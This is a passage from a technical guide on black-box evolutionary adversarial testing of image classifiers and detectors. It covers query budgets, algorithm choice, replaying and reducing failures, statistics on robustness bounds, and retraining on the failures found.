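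Searches often use far fewer queries than the maximum, because successful runs stop early. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, CMA-ES used an average of 294 queries per image at a limit of 0.05, so 100 images would take about 29,000 queries out of a possible million. At a limit of 0.01 they would take about 322,000, and for a chosen wrong label about 548,000. A robust model takes the most queries to test, since nearly every search uses its full query budget.

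Batching speeds up a population search on a single image. If a detector processes 16 images together in 80 milliseconds, EvoAttack's 2,000 generations take 160 seconds instead of 640. A search with one candidate can't batch its own steps, because each depends on the last. But the tester can run it on 16 different images in parallel and send one candidate from each as a batch, so the population search loses its time advantage when there are many images to test.

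A population-based search saves time when there is only one image and the model is behind a slow connection, because it can send several queries at once. If each request takes 300 milliseconds and the service accepts 16 at once, EvoAttack needs 10 minutes for its 32,000 queries. A search that tests one candidate at a time would need 2 hours and 40 minutes.

A pilot run can show how many queries are worth allowing. The tester runs the search on about 20 images with a generous maximum, such as 10,000 queries, and records the query at which each search succeeds. If nearly all successes come within 500 queries and the other searches reach the maximum without succeeding, five runs of 2,000 queries from new starts will probably find more adversarial inputs than a single run of 10,000.

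The tester can also spend the budget in stages. If each of 100 images gets 1,000 queries and 80 searches succeed, the remaining 20 can get 10,000 more each, for a total of at most 300,000 queries. Allowing every search 11,000 queries from the start would raise the maximum to 1.1 million. The baseline has to follow the same stages.

Comparing algorithms by their average query count over successful runs is misleading, as Roith and colleagues warn. In their one-pixel test on VGG-16, the (1+1) strategy averaged 30 queries per success and differential evolution averaged 1,555, but differential evolution fooled more than twice as many images. Its extra successes were on harder images, which raised its average. It is clearer to report the share of all images that each algorithm has fooled within 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

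### Picking an algorithm

The published results support the following first choices. The sizes are rough.

| Access and search region | What the tester wants | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | One failure | A search that shrinks the change to an image the model already gets wrong |
| Scores, up to about 50 numbers that include positions | One failure | Differential evolution |
| Scores, up to about 50 smooth settings, such as blur or camera angle | One failure | CMA-ES, as in CMA-Search |
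| Scores, a grid of up to a few thousand values | A chosen wrong label, or any error in a narrow range | CMA-ES, or its diagonal version if memory or time is short |
| Scores, most of a large image | Any wrong label | Square Attack |
| Scores, any region | Many different failures | A genetic algorithm with an archive, or MAP-Elites |

The query budget can justify a different algorithm from the one the table suggests. With 300 queries per image, a population of 70 has only about four generations, so a single candidate with a good starting point is safer. With 10,000 or more, a population or repeated restarts can use queries that a single candidate would waste if it got stuck. If the model's scores are noisy, algorithms that average over many candidates, such as CMA-ES, have an advantage over those that accept or reject each change based on one comparison.

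All these comparisons used image classifiers, except the test of EvoAttack against random search. There is less evidence for detectors, though in the GARSDC tests a plain genetic algorithm did worse than a random-rectangle attack on one detector. Before the main run on a detector, the tester should therefore try the chosen algorithm and a single-candidate search on about 20 images, with the same fitness function and number of queries for both.

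## Checking a run and interpreting its results

When a search ends, its log may list hundreds of failures, and some may come from bugs in the search program. The tester should check the failures in the following order before interpreting any totals.

1. Reload each saved file and reproduce the failure outside the search program.
2. Confirm that the model handles the unaltered image correctly.
3. Confirm that the changes stay within the region and the range.
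4. Remove the changes that the failure doesn't need.
5. Merge duplicates.
6. Repeat the search with new random seeds.

### Replaying failures from saved files

The replay script should share no code with the search. It loads one image file, passes it through the deployed software at the operating thresholds and prints the result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for evaluating defences, also recommends a one-line script that classifies an input with the defence in place.

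Many attack tools produce some adversarial images that stop working when their pixel values are converted to whole numbers. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 open-source tools for this in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. For ten of the 14, no change of settings reduced the problem.

How the software converts fractional pixel values to whole numbers also matters. It may round up, cut off the decimals or round to the nearest whole number (*DMS*, 2024). A value of 100.3 becomes 101 under the first rule and 100 under the other two.

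If rounding removes a failure, the tester can sometimes restore it. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) rounds each image and, if the failure disappears, changes one pixel value at a time to bring it back. This always worked in the paper's experiments, and the reported success rates include only rounded images. With black-box access, each trial uses a query, so rounding during the search usually takes fewer queries than repairing images afterward.

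If the deployed system receives JPEG files, the replay has to use them too. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed the errors caused by small gradient-based changes, but not those caused by larger ones.

The same script should then process the original image. If the model gets it wrong, the altered version isn't an adversarial example. If the model gets many originals wrong, the program is probably preparing the images incorrectly. The tester should calculate the size and position of the changes from the two saved files, not from the noise stored by the search.

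People still have to confirm that each altered input has the same correct answer as the original. In the experiments in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), two older test generators produced mainly corrupted or invalid inputs.

### Removing changes that the failure doesn't need

To find out which changes matter, a program can restore the original values in half of the changed pixels and query the model. If the failure remains, the program keeps the restored values. Otherwise, it puts the changes back and tries the other half. It then splits the remaining changes into smaller groups and repeats the process, down to single pixels.

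Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian because of 5 of 4,000 changed pixels. The splitting has 12 levels, and the program tests at most 10 groups at each, so the reduction takes no more than about 120 queries. Restoring the pixels one by one would take 4,000 queries.

While the program restores pixels, each query must check for the same failure that the search found, or a missed pedestrian may turn into a displaced box. The check should also require the same minimum severity as the search. Otherwise the program keeps restoring pixels until the image barely causes the failure, and a slight disturbance could then correct the error.

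The reduced image shows one set of changes that is enough to cause the failure, but trying the groups in a different order may leave a different set. The tester should also keep the unreduced file, since the failure it causes is often more stable.

### Merging duplicates and repeating the search

Two altered versions of an image are probably duplicates if the same object fails in the same way and the remaining changes overlap. Images from a simulator need a different comparison, because turning the camera slightly can shift every pixel while the scene stays the same. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) compares such images using features from a separate pre-trained network. It treats two images as different only if their distance exceeds the median distance between pairs in a set of 1,000 random images.

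Repeating a run with new random seeds shows how reliably the search finds a failure. If a single run succeeds on an image 30% of the time, five runs will include at least one success 83% of the time. A report therefore has to specify whether its success rate is per run or for the best of several runs.

Repeated runs also help to show whether the list of failure categories is complete. The share of failures that are the only one in their category is a standard estimate of the chance that the next failure will belong to a new category. If four of 50 independent failures are each the only one in their category, that chance is about 8%.

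### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness is flat from the start | The changes don't reach the model, the scores are rounded, or the model returns only labels | Cover the object with grey and see whether the fitness changes |
| Fitness levels off early | Selection pressure is too high, or the region is too small | Measure how much the candidates differ, then enlarge the region |
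| Failures occur only at the edge of the range | The range is barely wide enough, or the algorithm always uses the full range | Shrink each change by 10% and replay it |
| Failures vanish when saved | The file can't store fractional values, or compression removes the changes | Round or compress each candidate before querying |
| One failure category dominates | The fitness or descriptor rewards the easiest error, or the model has one major weakness | Run a targeted search for each of the other categories |
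| Nearly every image fails in the first generation | The program prepares images incorrectly, or the range is too wide | Replay the originals and look at the altered images |

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) provides automatic checks for several warning signs. The checks are meant for gradient attacks, but four are also useful for evolutionary search.

- **Unstable scores:** the program queries 100 copies of an image with tiny random changes. If the attack's loss, its equivalent of fitness, differs from the original's by an average of 10% or more, following individual scores is unreliable.
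- **Lost successes:** an attack may find an adversarial image, continue, and return a later image that doesn't fool the model. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the four most widely used Python attack libraries.
- **Unfinished search:** the program records the best loss so far and calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last 10 steps. If the share is at least 1%, the attack probably stopped too early.
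- **Failure without limits:** the program removes the perturbation limit. An adversarial image must then exist, because the attack could turn the original into an image of another class. If the attack still fails, it is stuck or its loss function is unsuitable.

For an evolutionary run of 2,000 generations, the last 200 are a more sensible window than the last 10 for checking whether fitness is still improving. If fitness rose from −6 to −1 over the whole run and by 0.3 in the last 200 generations, that window accounts for 6% of the total gain, and the search needs more queries. An evolutionary search without limits can also fail because it has too few queries, so painting over the object by hand is a quicker way to test the scoring code.

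*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds that with very large changes, the model should do no better than random guessing.

### What the results prove

A failure that passes the replay and the human check proves that at least one input within the stated limits makes this version of the model fail. It doesn't show how often such inputs occur in use.

An unsuccessful search proves much less. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95 of 100 unaltered images, and the search fools it on 30 of those. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly under every allowed change, is then at most 65%. A better search might lower this bound. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) points out that attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that a weak attack can leave it far above the true value.

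This gap was measured on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. All the classifiers in the table had undergone adversarial training. AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with Square Attack and requires access to the model's weights. Square Attack, used alone, was the most successful black-box attack on these models.

| Classifier | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success |
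|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 42.9% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% |

Square Attack's success rate was only 32% to 41% of AutoAttack's, so a tester who relied on it would have missed most of the failures. More queries don't necessarily close such a gap. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query budgets of two attacks that use substitute models as well as queries, one attack's success rate on a defended ResNet-50 rose from 13.8% to 14.1% and the other's from 32.7% to 37.8%.

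Black-box attacks did much better on an undefended ResNet-50. An unsuccessful search is therefore especially weak evidence of robustness for a model trained to resist attacks. *FrameShield* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a defended model that detects unusual events in video. Two attacks that estimate gradients from queries reduced the model's performance less than a 1,000-step white-box attack did.

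### Cross-checking with gradients and proofs

A tester who has the model's weights should run a gradient attack on the images where the evolutionary search found no failure, using the same region, range and definition of failure. If the gradient attack succeeds on any of these images, the search missed a failure.

A white-box attack should normally be stronger than a black-box one, and *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) uses this as one of its checks for hidden or distorted gradients. If evolution succeeds on many images where the gradient attack fails, the gradient attack is probably misconfigured, or the model's gradients are misleading.

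For detectors, one option is AFOG, a gradient attack published in 2025 that learns which pixels to change most. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues used it to reduce a DETR detector's mean average precision from 42.1 to 4.1 out of 100 in 10 steps, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031. They list a result of 6.0 for GARSDC, the genetic algorithm that starts from substitute models' images, with more than 3,000 iterations and a limit of 0.05. The figures come from separate papers, so the comparison is only rough.

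Gradient attacks can miss weaknesses too. On another detector, AlignDETR, the general form of AFOG reduced precision from 51.4 to 18.1, while a version that makes objects vanish reduced it to 1.6. A tester looking for missed pedestrians should therefore choose a gradient attack designed to make objects vanish.

Formal verification instead tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the answer. The calculation is simplest for a linear model, in which the correct label's lead over a rival label is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Changing each value by up to ε can reduce this lead by at most ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. If the lead is 2, the sum is 150 and ε is 0.01, the lead can fall by at most 1.5, so the correct label stays ahead. If ε is 0.02, the lead could fall by 3, and the proof fails.

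Verification programs calculate similar bounds through each layer of a neural network. The bounds usually loosen with each layer, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. Djilani and colleagues note that calculating the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method is fast in every case.

Suppose attacks find failures on 30 of 100 images and a verification program proves the model robust on 45 others. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 70%, and the other 25 images are unresolved. Reporting all three numbers is more honest than counting the unresolved images as robust.

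### What small samples can show

In its 30-image test, EvoAttack succeeded on every image. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be p³⁰. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value at which this chance is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/30) = 0.884.

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 88%, where the attack would fail on roughly one image in nine. The table gives the limits for other sample sizes.

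| Images tested | Lower limit if all succeed | Upper limit if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 30 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |
| 300 | 99% | 1% |

The right-hand column bounds how often this search would succeed on similar images, not how often failures exist. Both columns assume that the images are a random, independent sample. Thirty consecutive frames from one drive may provide little more information than a single image, and running the search five times on each of 30 images doesn't produce 150 independent images.

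Success rates depend on the range, the query budget and which images count, so a rate means little without them.

A median over successful runs has the same flaw as an average, because it can rise when a search also succeeds on hard images. The tester can avoid this by including every image and treating each unsuccessful run as longer than the budget. Suppose the budget is 10,000 queries. Search A succeeds on 40 of 100 images, each within 300 queries. Search B succeeds on the same 40 just as quickly, and on another 50 after 2,000 to 8,000 queries each. Over all 100 images, A's median is "more than 10,000" and B's is between 2,000 and 8,000.

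Small samples are also a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose the search fools model A on 12 of 30 images and model B on 17 of the same 30. The difference comes only from images where the search fooled one model but not the other. If it fooled only A on 2 images and only B on 7, two equally vulnerable models would produce a split at least this uneven 18% of the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* likewise recommends comparing attacks image by image instead of by their averages.

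A larger sample doesn't help compare models if the attack succeeds about equally often on all of them. Djilani and colleagues tested four large models with the same type of defence, and Square Attack succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9% of images for each. A ranking also applies only to the attacks used to produce it. A fifth model, which combines a defended network with an undefended one, ranked second against AutoAttack, but several attacks that use substitute models fooled it more often than they fooled classifiers with much older defences.

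### Retraining on the failures

Adding the failures to the training data can improve a model, but the size of the improvement depends on how the tester chose them. Enki is a testing tool that uses novelty search to choose environmental conditions, such as the size and position of a raindrop on the camera lens. It applies each condition to many images and archives the conditions whose effects on the model differ most. Its descriptor of these effects includes which neurons activate, so a tester with only black-box access would have to omit that part.

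The Enki paper compares the method with random conditions and with DeepTest, which greedily selects changes that activate more neurons. With raindrops, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on Enki's images than on DeepTest's, and 18 points lower than on random ones. On KITTI driving scenes, a detector's recall (the share of objects it found) was about 7 points lower with Enki than with either alternative.

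The differences for brightness and contrast were much larger on the classifier, at 45 to 53 points, but the permitted settings included a completely black image and a uniformly grey one, in which nobody could recognise the object. The raindrop results are therefore better evidence that variety exposes real weaknesses.

The developers then retrained both models, altering about half of the training images with either Enki's conditions or random ones. Their robustness score is higher when the altered images change the model's output less. The table shows the change from the original model. The figures for random conditions are calculated from the published differences.

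| Condition | Classifier, Enki | Classifier, random | Detector, Enki | Detector, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +4.70 | +3.74 | +1.42 | +0.70 |
| Contrast | +4.99 | +3.31 | +2.59 | +1.94 |
| Raindrop | +2.93 | +1.98 | +1.19 | −1.19 |
| All combined | +2.67 | +2.22 | +5.76 | +4.25 |

Enki's conditions helped more in every case, but random conditions alone provided 66% to 83% of the classifier's gain. The developers didn't retrain a model on DeepTest's images, so the experiment doesn't show how greedy selection would compare. The altered test images used the same simulated effects as the training images, so the results don't show whether either model got better at handling real rain.

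Attaoui and colleagues tested their network on real photographs. It labels every pixel in a street scene, and its IoU for cars compares the predicted car pixels with the true ones. An evolutionary search chooses the position and direction of a car in a simulator, and an image generator turns each view into a realistic street scene. They added at most 900 of these images to 2,975 training photographs, retrained the network and repeated the process ten times. The table gives the IoU for cars on real photographs that weren't in the training data.

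| Additional training | Median IoU | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| More training on the original photographs | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Randomly chosen generated images | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Images from a search for errors alone | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Images from a search for errors and variety | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Searching for variety as well as errors gave the best result. The gain over the original network is uncertain, because the paper gives that network's average on the same photographs as 0.71 in one place and 0.80 in another. The comparison between the retrained networks doesn't depend on that figure.

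These images were new scenes rather than photographs with added noise. Attaoui and colleagues write that retraining on inputs from adversarial attacks tends to reduce accuracy, so retraining on pixel-level failures may not bring the same benefit.

Retraining can also protect a model only against the search that supplied the failures. Suppose the search fooled the original model on 40 of 100 images and fools the retrained one on 5, while a gradient attack's successes fall only from 60 to 55. Most of the apparent improvement is specific to the first search. To detect this, the tester should keep some images and at least one different attack out of the retraining, then use them to test the new model. Training on several kinds of attack, as Winter and colleagues did with detectors, may reduce the problem. The tester should also remeasure accuracy on unaltered images, which may have fallen even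 if the model resists more attacks.
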